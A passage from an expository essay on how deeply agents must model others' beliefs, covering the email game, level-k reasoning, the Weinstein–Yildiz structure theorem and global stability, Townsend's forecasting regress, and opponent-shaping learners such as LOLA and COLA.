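2. If general 2 has received nothing, either the enemy is strong or the first email went missing. The probability of a strong enemy is 1/(1 + ε), which is 99% when ε = 0.01, so general 2 stays home.
3. Suppose general 1 has sent one email and heard nothing back. Either its email went missing, which had probability ε, or the email arrived and the reply went missing, which had probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that its own email went missing is therefore ε/(ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε), which is more than one half. In that case, general 2 has received nothing and stays home, by step 2. So general 1 gives less than ½ to general 2 attacking. It needed ⅔, so it stays home.
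4. Suppose general 2 has received one email, confirmed it and heard nothing more. The same calculation gives a probability of 1/(2 − ε) that the confirmation went missing, which would leave general 1 in the position described in step 3. General 2 stays home.

The same odds apply at every later message, so the argument holds however many messages get through. With ε = 0.01, a general awaiting confirmation thinks there is a 50.25% chance that its own last message was lost, and attacking is worth at most −0.51. A general that has handled a hundred messages is certain that the enemy is weak, but it stays home because a general that had handled ninety-nine would. That general would stay home because one that had handled ninety-eight would, and so on down to a general that thinks the enemy is strong.

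General 1 would earn 0.485 on average instead of 0 if it attacked whenever the enemy was weak and general 2 attacked whenever it had received an email. But general 1 would then prefer to stay home after sending a single unanswered email, which would give general 2 a reason to stay home after receiving only one email, and so on for each further email. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

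### What a truncated general does

Suppose a general represents only k orders of belief and assumes that everything above them is common knowledge. If it has handled fewer than k messages, the remaining doubt falls within those orders, so it can follow the steps above and stays home. If it has handled k or more, its beliefs at those orders are the same as they would be after a public announcement, so it attacks if it favours the better of the two equilibria. Raising k from 10 to 100 only moves the switch from 10 messages to 100.

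A level-k general also attacks eventually. Strzalecki assumes that level-0 generals always attack and proves that a level-k general 1 attacks once it has sent more than k/2 messages, and a level-k general 2 once it has sent more than (k − 1)/2. These thresholds are exact if each general believes that the other is one level below it:

| Level | General 1 attacks after sending | General 2 attacks after sending |
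|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 message | 1 message |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 100 | 51 | 50 |

Each extra pair of levels raises both thresholds by one message. The generals still attack in some cases under any finite cutoff, and they stop attacking entirely only when the cutoff is removed.

The base-level model matters more than the depth. If level-0 generals choose at random, as researchers usually assume, then p is ½ for a level-1 general, who stays home, as does every general at a higher level, no matter how many messages they have received. Strzalecki's results require level-0 generals to attack with a probability above ⅔ once they have received enough messages, however many that is.

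### The structure theorem

Deep doubts make people cautious in the email game, but they can just as easily make people bold, as Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) show in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*.

In their version, attacking together gives each general a payoff of θ, attacking alone gives θ − 1, and staying home gives 0. Half of all messages are lost. When θ = 2/5, a general should attack if the probability that the other attacks is above 3/5. Suppose first that the alternative to θ = 2/5 is θ = −2/5, where attacking is always worse than staying home. Then both generals stay home, for the same reason as before.

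The second version replaces −2/5 with 6/5, a value at which attacking always pays. A general 2 that has received nothing assigns probability ⅔ to θ = 6/5, so it attacks. A general 1 that has sent one email and heard nothing assigns probability ⅔ to the email being lost, and therefore at least ⅔ to general 2 attacking. This exceeds 3/5, so general 1 attacks too, and the same reasoning applies after any number of emails. For any k, both versions contain a general that knows through k orders that θ = 2/5, but it must stay home in the first version and attack in the second.

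The structure theorem extends this to all games with finitely many players and actions that satisfy a richness condition. The condition is that each action is strictly dominant (better than the alternatives whatever the other players do) at some possible value of the payoff parameters. If an action is rationalizable for a type from a finite type space, then for every k there is another type whose first k orders of belief are almost identical and for which that action is the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one after further small changes to the new type's beliefs.

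Game theorists often deal with multiple rationalizable actions by adding a rule for choosing among them, such as playing the better equilibrium. If the richness condition holds, then for any such rule, some type with nearly the same low-order beliefs has only one rationalizable action, and the rule excluded it. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a prediction survives small errors about beliefs only if it was already true of every rationalizable action.

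If a type has only one rationalizable action, a deep enough cutoff gives the right answer for that type. This is true even in the email game, where a general needs one more order of beliefs than the number of messages it has handled. But no single depth is enough for every general. If several actions are rationalizable, no finite depth determines which one the agent should take.

### How much k orders reveal

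In *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz calculate exactly how much an observer can conclude about a player's choice from knowing the first k orders of its beliefs, for games in which players choose quantities. They take all the quantities that some type would choose in the equilibrium being played and apply the best-response rule k times. The result is the set of quantities the player might choose, depending on its beliefs above order k.

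The earlier supply example shows how much the number of firms matters. Suppose that demand is 1, that the firms know this through k orders, and that each firm could initially supply anything from 0 to ½. With two firms, applying the rule once narrows the range to between ¼ and ½, applying it again narrows it to between ¼ and ⅜, and the range keeps halving towards ⅓. This case satisfies the contraction condition, so deep beliefs cannot make much difference. With three firms, a firm's rivals may together supply anything from 0 to 1, so its best responses still run from 0 to ½, and the range does not narrow however many orders of knowledge the firms have.

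Weinstein and Yildiz prove that with enough firms, an observer can't rule out any output up to the monopoly level, even if the observer knows which equilibrium the firms are playing and it is common knowledge that payoffs are within a tiny distance of their actual values. This result doesn't require the richness condition.

Repeating the game doesn't solve the problem either. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz show that for any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee alone, some small change in beliefs makes those payoffs the only rationalizable ones. This holds even if the players with changed beliefs regard the discount factor and the structure of the repeated game as common knowledge.

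### How much doubt is reasonable?

There are two reasons not to apply the structure theorem to every system that truncates beliefs. One is that closeness in the theorem depends only on beliefs at the moment of choice, not on how the players came to hold them. In the version of the email game where everyone attacks, θ = 2/5 has a probability of only ½ before any emails go out. Weinstein and Yildiz note that Kajii and Morris (1997) reached a different conclusion by requiring the starting probabilities to be close as well. Under that requirement, a nearby model can still select staying home, but none can select attacking. If agents do start from a known common distribution, Kajii and Morris's test seems more relevant.

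The other reason is that richness is a strong assumption. Penta (2013) describes it as essentially dropping every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs, which makes the test needlessly demanding in many settings. In an auction, for example, richness would require some bidder to prefer a low bid whatever the others do, but a bidder who cares only about winning and the price has no reason to prefer one losing bid to another.

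In *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, Wang (2026) drops the richness condition for games with several moves. In these games, richness would mean that any surprising move by an opponent could be rational under some payoffs, so a surprise would reveal very little. Wang proves that the structure theorem holds in this setting if and only if every rationalizable strategy is the only rationalizable one for some type with the same information about payoffs. This requirement refers to the whole universal type space, but checking it takes only finite-dimensional optimization.

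In one of Wang's applications, the players doubt only whether they can see each other's actions. Each player has an action it would choose if it moved first and the other player could see its move. Wang shows that a prediction made up of this action and the best response to the other player's corresponding action is always robust to such doubts. When the enemy is known to be weak, the prediction for the two generals is that both attack, because a general who moved first would attack and the other would follow. The joint attack survives doubts about who can see whose actions, even though doubts about the enemy's strength ruled it out in the email game. A designer who wants to know whether a cutoff is safe therefore has to specify what the agents might be uncertain about at the deeper levels.

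### A better measure of closeness

After a hundred emails, the generals' beliefs look almost identical to common knowledge if we compare them order by order, starting from the lowest. But the generals behave completely differently from how they would under common knowledge, so this can't be the right comparison for predicting what they do.

Monderer and Samet proposed a different approximation to common knowledge in 1989. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on at every order. Unlike knowledge up to order k, common p-belief allows some doubt, but limits it equally at every order.

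We can check this without working through every level of the hierarchy if we find an event that implies the fact and that everyone believes with probability at least p whenever it happens. In the email game, one candidate is the event that at least n messages have been sent, where n is above 1. If exactly n have been sent, the general who received message n − 1 and sent message n is sure of the event. The other general, who is waiting for message n, thinks it more likely that its own message n − 1 was lost, and gives the event a probability of only (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is 49.75% when ε = 0.01. No other event allows a higher p, so the enemy's weakness is never common p-belief for any p of ½ or more, however many messages are sent. The generals would need p to be above ⅔ to attack together.

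Suppose that a mediator emails both generals when the enemy is weak, that each email independently goes missing with probability 0.01, and that nobody confirms receipt. A general who gets the email knows that the enemy is weak but doesn't know that the other general knows it, so they have just one order of shared knowledge. But each is 99% sure that the other got the email too. If both attack when they get it, attacking is worth 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) studies a game of this kind and finds that the players can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. One order of knowledge from a symmetric source helps the generals coordinate more than a hundred orders from a chain of confirmations.

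Strzalecki describes how later researchers built on Monderer and Samet's idea to find notions of closeness under which behaviour changes continuously in every game. By those standards, the generals are far from common knowledge after a hundred emails. He adds that this is true by definition, because researchers designed the measure to separate beliefs that lead to different behaviour. A designer can use it to establish that two models differ, but it doesn't make the difference any easier to detect from the first k orders.

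### When shallow reasoners do better

With ε = 0.01, two level-10 generals attack together in about 90% of the cases where the enemy is weak, and one attacks alone in less than 1%. General 1 earns about 0.45 on average, while fully rational generals earn nothing. But a level-10 general 1 loses 0.90 on average if its partner always stays home.

Because of the cutoff, a level-10 general can't represent a partner who reasons without limit, so the general may attack alone. The cutoff can improve coordination, but only if the partner expects the general to attack. An agent that secretly truncates its beliefs therefore risks acting alone without improving coordination.

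Strzalecki's main result concerns these expectations. In the level-k table, the thresholds rise without limit, so no number of messages is enough to make generals of every depth attack. In a cognitive hierarchy, a few messages can be enough, as they are with the earlier value of τ = 1.5 and level-0 generals who always attack. After one email, a general 2 of any depth attacks. It worries that its confirmation was lost, but a general 1 who didn't receive the confirmation stays home only if it does three or more steps of reasoning, and less than a fifth of the population does. A general 1 of any depth therefore attacks once it has sent two emails.

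Strzalecki proves that such a threshold exists whenever beliefs about others' depth satisfy a fairly weak condition. Roughly, as generals reason more deeply, they must not keep placing more than (2 − ε)/3 of their belief, about 66%, on opponents who reason almost as deeply as they do. The bound is (2 − ε)/3 because, given the payoffs, a general stays home if it assigns a probability above ⅓ to the other staying home. The chance that its own last message went missing is 1/(2 − ε), and multiplying this by (2 − ε)/3 gives ⅓. A level-k general violates the condition because it places all of its belief on the level just below.

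All the generals can still attack when some of them reason without limit. Suppose that a share δ of them do, and that they know δ. After enough messages, the other generals attack, so an unlimited reasoner's expected payoff from attacking is at least (1 − δ) − 2δ = 1 − 3δ. If δ is below one third, this is positive and everyone attacks. Strzalecki emphasises that an agent's behaviour here depends mainly on its beliefs about others. Making the agent deeper has no effect unless those beliefs also change, and changing them can alter its behaviour even if its depth stays the same.

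People seem to benefit from a shared cutoff at first and then lose that benefit with experience. Strzalecki cites an experiment, reported in a 2003 book by Camerer, in which people played a version of the email game with a cap on the number of messages. In early rounds, everyone who had seen six or more messages attacked. As they played more rounds with changing partners, they waited for more messages before attacking, until they wanted more than the cap allowed. They may have learned to expect deeper reasoning from others, or begun to reason more deeply themselves. The experiment is suggestive at best, because the cap makes this formally a different game and Strzalecki notes that people behave differently in some similar games. Still, it raises the possibility that learning agents will also lose the benefit of a shared cutoff as they learn about one another.

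Deep beliefs can lose their influence on actions even without a limit on depth. *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information* (Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin, 2020) lets players doubt each other's rationality, with a separate level of confidence at each order. Deep beliefs can still select any rationalizable action, as in the structure theorem, if confidence stays above a threshold at every order, but not if it falls to zero as the order rises. According to Wang's summary, Heifetz and Kets (2018) introduce doubts about the ability to reason and find that some narrower predictions then survive small changes in beliefs. An agent that reasons as deeply as it can may therefore still be stable if it gives enough weight to the possibility that others do not.

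### Finite models that keep the right behaviour

Low-order beliefs are a poor basis for truncation, but other descriptions of a type can also be truncated. *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability* (Gossner and Veiel, 2026) fixes one finite game and describes each type by which actions it discards in each round of elimination. In the email game, a general who has handled more messages discards attacking in a later round. This produces infinitely many different descriptions, so no finite type space can reproduce them all exactly.

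However, a finite type space can approximate the final outcome as closely as we like. Gossner and Veiel's truncation records, for each type, the first M rounds and the set of actions left at the end. This changes the joint probabilities of payoffs and final action sets by at most the probability that some player is still discarding actions after round M, which goes to zero as M grows. An earlier construction by Lipman (2003) could match any fixed number of belief orders with a finite model, but it changed the higher orders and so gave no control over behaviour.

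For the two generals, the probability that one of them is still discarding actions after round M is ½(1 − ε)ᴹ⁻¹. This falls below 1% after seven rounds if half of all messages go missing, but takes about 390 rounds if only one in a hundred does. The guarantee takes longer to reach when email is more reliable because the generals have to reason through a longer chain of confirmations.

The approximation applies only to the game for which it was built, and it assumes that all players share a common prior. Gossner and Veiel prove that a small model with nearly the right behaviour exists. The larger limitation for a working agent is that building the model their way requires solving the full game first, because the truncated record includes the actions that survive at the end.

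## When do the higher levels hardly matter?

A doubt a hundred orders deep makes no practical difference in the two firms' supply game, though it can keep both generals at home in the email game. A firm that expects its rival to supply one more unit cuts its own supply by only half a unit, so the effect of a change in beliefs shrinks each time it passes from one firm's reasoning to the other's. A general can only attack or stay home, and a tiny change in what the general expects can change that decision.

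### Seven orders for two firms

Substituting firm 2's best-response rule into firm 1's once gives

q₁ = E₁[θ]/2 − E₁E₂[θ]/4 + E₁E₂[q₁]/4

The last term is the leftover expectation about supply, and its weight has fallen from ½ to ¼. Each further substitution adds a belief about demand and halves that weight, so once the formula contains k beliefs about demand, the weight is 1/2ᵏ. In equilibrium each firm supplies between 0 and 1, so Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that the first k orders of expectations determine a firm's supply to within 1/2ᵏ. Seven orders are enough for an error below 0.01, because 1/2⁷ is about 0.008.

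Suppose firm 1's expectations equal 1 at each of the first seven orders. The first seven terms of the series add up to 0.3359, and the remaining terms can subtract at most 0.0078. Firm 1 therefore supplies between 0.3281 and 0.3359, whatever it believes at order eight and above. If θ = 1 were common knowledge, it would supply ⅓.

The base-level model hardly matters here either. If both firms know that θ = 1 and a level-0 firm supplies q₀, a level-k firm supplies

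⅓ + (−½)ᵏ(q₀ − ⅓)

Changing the level-0 firm's supply from 0 to 1 only changes the level-7 firm's supply from 0.3359 to 0.3281. But for the generals, changing level-0 players' behavior could change the choice at every higher level.

### The general condition

Most best responses depend on more than averages, so the general result needs a measure of the distance between beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz match the actions in one belief to those in the other as closely as possible, then take the average distance between matched actions. Suppose a firm thinks its rival is equally likely to supply 0.2 or 0.4, then revises this to 0.3 or 0.5, again equally likely. The closest matching moves each action by 0.1, so the beliefs are 0.1 apart, and the firm's best response moves by 0.05. With several opponents, the distance counts only the opponent whose action moves most.

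A game has global stability under uncertainty if, for some number b below 1, the best responses to any two beliefs that agree about θ are at most b times as far apart as the beliefs. The best-response rule is then a contraction, and b plays the same role as the discount factor in value iteration. For the two firms, b = ½.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that if two types have the same beliefs through order k, their equilibrium actions differ by at most bᵏD, where D is the largest distance between any two of a player's equilibrium actions. The proof is by induction on k. The bound holds at k = 0 by the definition of D. Two types that agree through order k also agree about what the other players believe through order k − 1. If the bound holds at k − 1, the actions they expect from the others differ by at most bᵏ⁻¹D. Global stability then implies that their own actions differ by at most b times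 that, or bᵏD.

An agent that needs an error of at most ε must therefore represent k orders, where

k ≥ log(D/ε) / −log(b)

| b | Orders for an error of 1% of D | Orders for an error of 0.1% of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 135 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 688 |

Weinstein and Yildiz warn that the required order may be too high to be useful in practice, and the table shows why. At b = 0.95, an interactive POMDP agent that considered ten models per level would have to solve about 10⁹⁰ POMDPs to reach the guaranteed depth. The bound is a worst case over all possible hierarchies, so a designer who knows that opponents come from a small set of types may be able to prove a tighter one. But a designer who knows only that b is less than 1 has little basis for choosing a depth.

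Global stability also explains why the structure theorem is not a problem in these games. If every belief has a single best response, global stability leaves each type with only one rationalizable action, so there are no others that deep beliefs could select.

### Which games pass

When actions are numbers and payoffs are smooth, a designer can check for global stability without solving the game. For each opponent, Weinstein and Yildiz take the largest effect the opponent's action can have on a player's marginal payoff (the gain from doing slightly more) and divide it by the smallest effect the player's own action can have on it. They then add up these ratios across all opponents. If the total is below 1 for every player and some mild conditions hold, the game is globally stable.

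In the supply game, one more unit from a rival lowers a firm's marginal profit by 1, and one more unit of its own lowers it by 2, so each rival adds ½ to the total. Two firms pass, since the total is ½, but three fail, since it is exactly 1. The three-firm case is also the one in which knowing more orders did not narrow the range of possible supplies. If the firms sold slightly different goods, so that a rival's unit lowered the price by only half as much as the firm's own, each rival would add ¼ and up to four firms would pass.

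Global stability is much harder to get in games with a finite menu of actions. A general who thinks the other will attack with probability 0.66 stays home, and one who thinks the probability is 0.67 attacks. This 0.01 change in belief produces the largest possible change in action, which no b below 1 allows. The same problem arises with any finite menu, because as beliefs shift gradually, the best response must jump somewhere unless it doesn't depend on the other players at all. So an agent that always picks the single best item from a list, as many do, can never rely on global stability in a game where the others' choices affect its own.

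A designer can close the gap by making the agent less sensitive to payoffs, which lets it stop reasoning early. Suppose each general attacks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λg)), where g is the expected gain from attacking and λ sets the general's sensitivity to payoffs. Moving the other general's probability of attacking from 0 to 1 raises g by at most 3, and the response curve is never steeper than λ/4, so b is at most 3λ/4. With λ = 1, this bound is 0.75, and 17 orders of belief determine the probability of attacking to within one percentage point. But a general with λ = 1 attacks only 73% of the time when it is certain that a joint attack will succeed, and still attacks 12% of the time when it is certain that it will be alone. Raising λ makes the general respond more sharply, but the guarantee is lost above 4/3.

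### A series that converges and still misleads

An engineer might test a cutoff by adding levels until the answer stops changing. Weinstein and Yildiz give an example where a cutoff passes this test but the answer is still unreliable. Each of two players wants their action to match θ plus b times the other's action, so player i's payoff is −(aᵢ − θ − b·aⱼ)². The players share a prior in which θ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each sees a private signal x, equal to θ plus noise, and then expects θ to be vx, where v lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when signals are more accurate.

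Every further order of expectation brings in another factor of v. A player expects the other's expectation of θ to be v²x, its third-order expectation is v³x, and so on. Substituting best responses as before gives

a = vx + bv²x + b²v³x + … = vx/(1 − bv)

When b = 1.5 and v = 0.5, global stability fails because b is above 1. But each term is only 0.75 times the one before, so the series converges to 2x. A player who has seen x = 1 and adds up twenty terms gets 1.994. The twentieth term contributes only 0.002, so stopping there looks reasonable.

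However, the terms shrink only because the model assumes that the expectations halve at every order. The weight on the expectation of order k is bᵏ⁻¹, which grows with k. The table compares each term with what happens if only the player's actual expectation at that order is 0.01 higher than the model assumes.

| Order | Term in the series when x = 1 | Effect of an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
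| 5 | 0.158 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 22 |

An error of 0.01 at order 20 changes the answer by eleven times its correct value. With b = 0.5, the same error would change it by about 0.00000002. If the answer settles as more orders are included, the model's own high-order expectations add little, but they may still be wrong. A designer therefore needs to check the weights, which depend on the payoffs and determine how much an error at each order changes the answer.

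Truncation works less well when signals are more accurate. If v rises to 0.8, then bv = 1.2 and the terms grow without limit. The formula vx/(1 − bv) still gives an equilibrium, −4x, in which players who receive good news act as if it were bad. A player who sees x expects θ to be 0.8x and the other player's action to be −3.2x, so its best response is 0.8x + 1.5 × (−3.2x) = −4x, which confirms the equilibrium. No truncation comes close to this answer, because every partial sum has the opposite sign.

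### The same condition over time

Nyarko (1997), in *Convergence in Economic Models with Bayesian Hierarchies of Beliefs*, studied players who update hierarchies of beliefs as data arrive. Their actions converge to the Nash equilibrium for the true state of the world if the best-response rules are contractions and the players' beliefs are mutually absolutely continuous, which roughly means that no player rules out anything that another considers possible.

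Actions may cycle if beliefs fail the continuity condition. If the best responses are not contractions, any random process of actions may be consistent with players who optimise and update by Bayes' rule. We could then learn almost nothing from the players' actions about whether they were reasoning correctly.

Weinstein and Yildiz note that global stability implies Nyarko's contraction property when best responses are unique. Their result concerns convergence in depth, while Nyarko's concerns convergence in time, so showing that b is below 1 helps a designer establish both.

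### Forecasting the forecasts of others

Macroeconomists encountered the regress in models where agents keep receiving data about a world that keeps changing. Townsend (1983), in *Forecasting the Forecasts of Others*, described firms in separate markets that decide each period how much to invest. Demand in each market combines a persistent component, common to all markets, with a local shock that lasts one period. A firm that sees strong demand doesn't know which of the two caused it, and prices in other markets can help it tell. But those prices depend on how much other firms invested, and those firms based their investment on forecasts of the common component that relied partly on prices elsewhere.

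Higher-level beliefs may drop out of this model completely if every firm sees the exact average price across markets, along with demand in its own market. Chahrour and Jurado (2024), in *Revisiting the Forecasts of Others*, prove that each firm then invests as it would if all firms had pooled their information. The history of average prices reveals the history of average demand, which is all a firm needs to learn from the others. Pearlman and Sargent (2005), in *Knowing the Forecasts of Others*, found the same result in one of Townsend's models, where the firms turn out to know one another's forecasts because they all make the same ones.

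This depends on exactly what firms observe. In one of Chahrour and Jurado's examples, three markets respond differently to the common component, and market 1 moves in the opposite direction from the other two. If demand in every market is public, a temporary rise in market 1's demand makes firms in market 2 cut output. If these firms see only their own demand and an equally weighted average price, they raise output instead, because they think the higher average probably reflects a rise in common demand.

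In Townsend's original model, firms see the average price with some error, and Chahrour and Jurado prove that no finite list of variables describes the equilibrium exactly. Townsend suspected this, and made forecasting manageable by assuming that firms learn the full facts after a fixed number of periods, which is a cutoff in time instead of depth. *Rational Expectations Models with Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) proves that a finite description always exists if firms' signals follow certain standard linear processes, but may not exist if the signals aggregate other firms' decisions, as a market price does.

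A finite approximation can be accurate even when no exact finite description exists. In his 2009 slides *Private Information in Dynamic Macro Models*, Nimark explains why it is safe to drop high-order expectations in a class of linear models that includes problems like Townsend's. His argument concerns both the size of these expectations and the weight they get.

For size, take the firms' average expectation of order k and let them forecast it. If the forecasts are rational, their errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts themselves, so

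variance at order k = variance at order k + 1 + variance of the error

Expectations at one order therefore never vary more than those at the order below. The weights on high orders also approach zero. Suppose that a variable such as output would equal Gθ if everyone had full information. With private information, it is a weighted sum of θ and the average expectations at every order, and the weights must add up to G. An infinite sum can converge to a finite number only if its terms approach zero.

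That argument gives no rate, which a designer needs. *Dynamic Higher Order Expectations* (Nimark, 2017) gives explicit bounds on the error. The method computes one more order of expectations at a time, and Nimark proves that this procedure is a contraction that leads to the model's unique equilibrium. This holds if agents discount the future and the outside shocks follow stationary linear processes, meaning roughly that their statistical behaviour stays the same over time.

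A firm's investment in these models depends on what others will do in later periods. Discounting makes those periods less important, so it also makes the higher belief levels matter less, which it did not do in the beauty contest.

The size argument relies on common knowledge of rational expectations. If a firm's rivals hold systematically mistaken views of one another, their high-order expectations could be large enough to matter even with small weights. Weinstein and Yildiz's bound allows any beliefs at deep levels, but it requires bounded actions and b below 1. I would call theirs the more relevant test for software that will meet unfamiliar opponents if its conditions didn't fail so often.

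### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

Some learning algorithms contain the same recursion without representing beliefs. Suppose agent 1 adjusts its parameters x to reduce its loss L₁(x, y), and agent 2 adjusts its parameters y to reduce its loss L₂(x, y). A naive learner treats the other's parameters as fixed and steps in the direction that reduces its own loss fastest. Agent 2's naive step is −a times the slope of L₂ with respect to y, where a sets the step size.

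In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is about to take a naive step and tries to reduce its own loss after that step. Agent 2's step depends on x, so agent 1 can also choose x to influence that step, which researchers call opponent shaping. Agent 1 does this by differentiating through agent 2's update, so it needs access to agent 2's loss function and parameters.

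This can be an advantage. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) describes LOLA as one of the first general learning methods to discover tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where naive learners end up defecting. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. But when two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive, which is the same problem that two copies of a depth-l program have.

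The obvious remedy is to add levels. Higher-order LOLA (HOLA) defines each agent's step at order n + 1 as the best small step against an opponent who takes the order-n step. If h₁(n) and h₂(n) are the two agents' steps at order n, then

h₁(n + 1) = −a × the slope of L₁(x, y + h₂(n)) with respect to x

and likewise for agent 2. Order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is LOLA. If the steps settle as n grows, Willi and colleagues call the limit infinite-order LOLA. They prove that, as long as the slopes of the steps settle too, the limit is consistent, meaning that each agent's step is the right response to the step the other actually takes.

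### How depth behaves in the tandem game

Whether the steps settle depends on a, which Willi and colleagues call the look-ahead rate. In their tandem game, the losses are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Each agent gains by raising its own parameter, but both do worse if the total gets too large. Naive learners converge to a point on the line x + y = 1.

Write s for x + y. The game is symmetric, so both agents take the same step at each order, and the step has the form d(n) − c(n)s. After agent 2 takes its step, agent 1's loss is

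((1 − c(n))s + d(n))² − 2x

Differentiating with respect to x and multiplying by −a gives agent 1's next step, whose coefficients are

c(n + 1) = 2a(1 − c(n))²

d(n + 1) = 2a(1 − (1 − c(n))d(n))

Both coefficients start at 2a. For a = 0.1, the slope c takes the values 0.2, 0.128, 0.152, 0.144, 0.147 and so on, overshooting its limit of about 0.146 by less each time. Close to the limit, each further order multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − √(1 + 8a), which is about −0.34 here. The absolute value of this multiplier corresponds to b. It is below 1 only if a is below ⅜, and above that rate, values near the limit move away from it.

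At a = 0.3, the multiplier is −0.84, and reducing the gap by a factor of a hundred takes about 28 orders instead of 5. At a = 0.5, the slope alternates between 1 and 0 forever. At a = 1, the slope stays at 2, but d goes 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, in steps that grow without limit.

Willi and colleagues measured how far each order is from consistency, using a loss that is zero when each step is the right response to the other step.

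| Look-ahead rate a | Order 1 (LOLA) | Order 2 | Order 6 | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.000002 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 2.05 | 0.66 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.5 | 12.81 | 14.05 | 12.35 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 | 128 | 512 | 131,072 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The results closely match the recursion. Going from order 1 to order 6 makes the steps about 40,000 times more consistent at a = 0.1, barely changes their consistency at a = 0.5, and makes them about 1,000 times less consistent at a = 1.

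The original paper labels the order-2 column as order 3, which seems to be a mistake. At a = 1, the recursion gives a squared loss of 2²ⁿ⁺⁵ at order n, which is 128 at order 1, 512 at order 2, 2,048 at order 3 and 131,072 at order 6. The figures at a = 0.1 also fit order 2 if we divide the squared loss by a², since the recursion gives about 0.009 at order 2 and 0.001 at order 3. The caption describes the entries as logarithms, but they match the squared losses. None of this affects the paper's conclusion.

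### Solving for consistency directly

The last column of the table is for Consistent LOLA (COLA), which Willi and colleagues proposed as a replacement for the recursion. Consistency requires each agent's step to equal the right response to the other's step, which gives a pair of equations. COLA represents the two steps as neural networks, samples many values of x and y, and trains the networks to reduce the difference between the two sides of each equation. Because it doesn't compute the successive orders of LOLA, it doesn't depend on whether they converge. It also needs only second derivatives of the losses, whereas higher orders of LOLA generally need higher derivatives.

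Order 4 can be more consistent than COLA when a is small. In matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, order 4 has a consistency loss of 4 × 10⁻⁹ at a = 1, against 3 × 10⁻⁶ for COLA. At a = 10, the order-4 loss is 6.56 and COLA's is 0.002. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, order 4 has a loss of 9 × 10⁻⁸ at a = 0.03, against COLA's 0.16, but at a = 1 its loss is 381 and COLA's is about 1. If the recursion is a contraction, a few levels are accurate and there is little reason to train a network, but otherwise adding levels makes the result worse.

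Consistency can also improve behaviour. Willi and colleagues used a game in which one player offers to split $10 either equally or 8 to 2, and the other accepts or rejects the unequal offer. At a high look-ahead rate, COLA was the only method tested that reliably reached the equal split, but at low rates every method reached the unequal one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma at a high look-ahead rate, COLA played a noisier version of tit-for-tat and came close to the best total payoff.

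But consistency does not fix LOLA's best-known fault, which is that it can push agents away from stable fixed points, roughly the multi-player counterpart of local minima. Earlier researchers suspected that LOLA's inconsistency caused this, because each agent behaves as if it can shape the other without being shaped in return. Willi and colleagues prove, however, that in the tandem game no consistent pair of linear steps preserves more than one of the stable fixed points on the line x + y = 1, whatever the look-ahead rate.

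The recursion shows how much consistency helps. Suppose that a = 0.1 and the agents start with x = y. Naive learners come to rest at s = 1, with a loss of 0 each. Two LOLA agents come to rest at s = 1.31, with a loss of 0.41 each, and two infinite-order agents at s = 1.17, with a loss of 0.20 each. Unlimited depth removes about half of the loss that the first level added, but both agents would still do better without any look-ahead. Infinite-order agents each have a loss of 2a at rest, so their loss grows as they look further ahead (as a increases).

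The shaping itself seems to be responsible. An older method called LookAhead also anticipates the opponent's step, but treats it as something the agent can't influence. In the tandem game, its slope follows c(n + 1) = 2a(1 − c(n)), and the agents come to rest at s = 1 at every order. Its orders converge if a is below ½, and competitive gradient descent, a 2019 method, sums the whole series in one calculation. Schäfer and Anandkumar, who proposed it, claimed that the series recovered higher-order LOLA, but Willi and colleagues prove that it recovers higher-order LookAhead. An infinite hierarchy can therefore take little compute and leave stable fixed points in place, but competitive gradient descent also defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Without influence on each other's learning, the agents avoid the tandem game's problem but lose the route to tit-for-tat.

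There can also be more than one consistent answer. At a = 1, the tandem game has two consistent linear steps, −½(s − 2) and −2(s + 1). If both agents use the first, they reach s = 2 in one move and stay there, with a loss of 2 each if they started from equal values. If both use the second, each move triples their distance from s = −1. In both cases, the agents predict each other perfectly. Willi and colleagues found that separate training runs of COLA tended to produce similar solutions, but the equations do not guarantee this.

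Other methods do without consistency or without a model of the opponent's learning rule. Stable Opponent Shaping adds corrections to LOLA's step that guarantee convergence to stable fixed points, but its agents still make wrong assumptions about each other. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, from 2022, treats influencing an opponent as a separate learning problem and assumes nothing about how the opponent learns, so it has no recursion to truncate.

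## How many levels does one learner need for its own uncertainty?

Even without opponents, a learner faces a regress about its own uncertainty. Suppose a program estimates the probability of rain at 0.9. Its forecasts have sometimes been badly off, so it assigns a probability of only 0.9 to that estimate being right. The second 0.9 is also an estimate, so it needs its own probability, and so on.

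### Hume's regress

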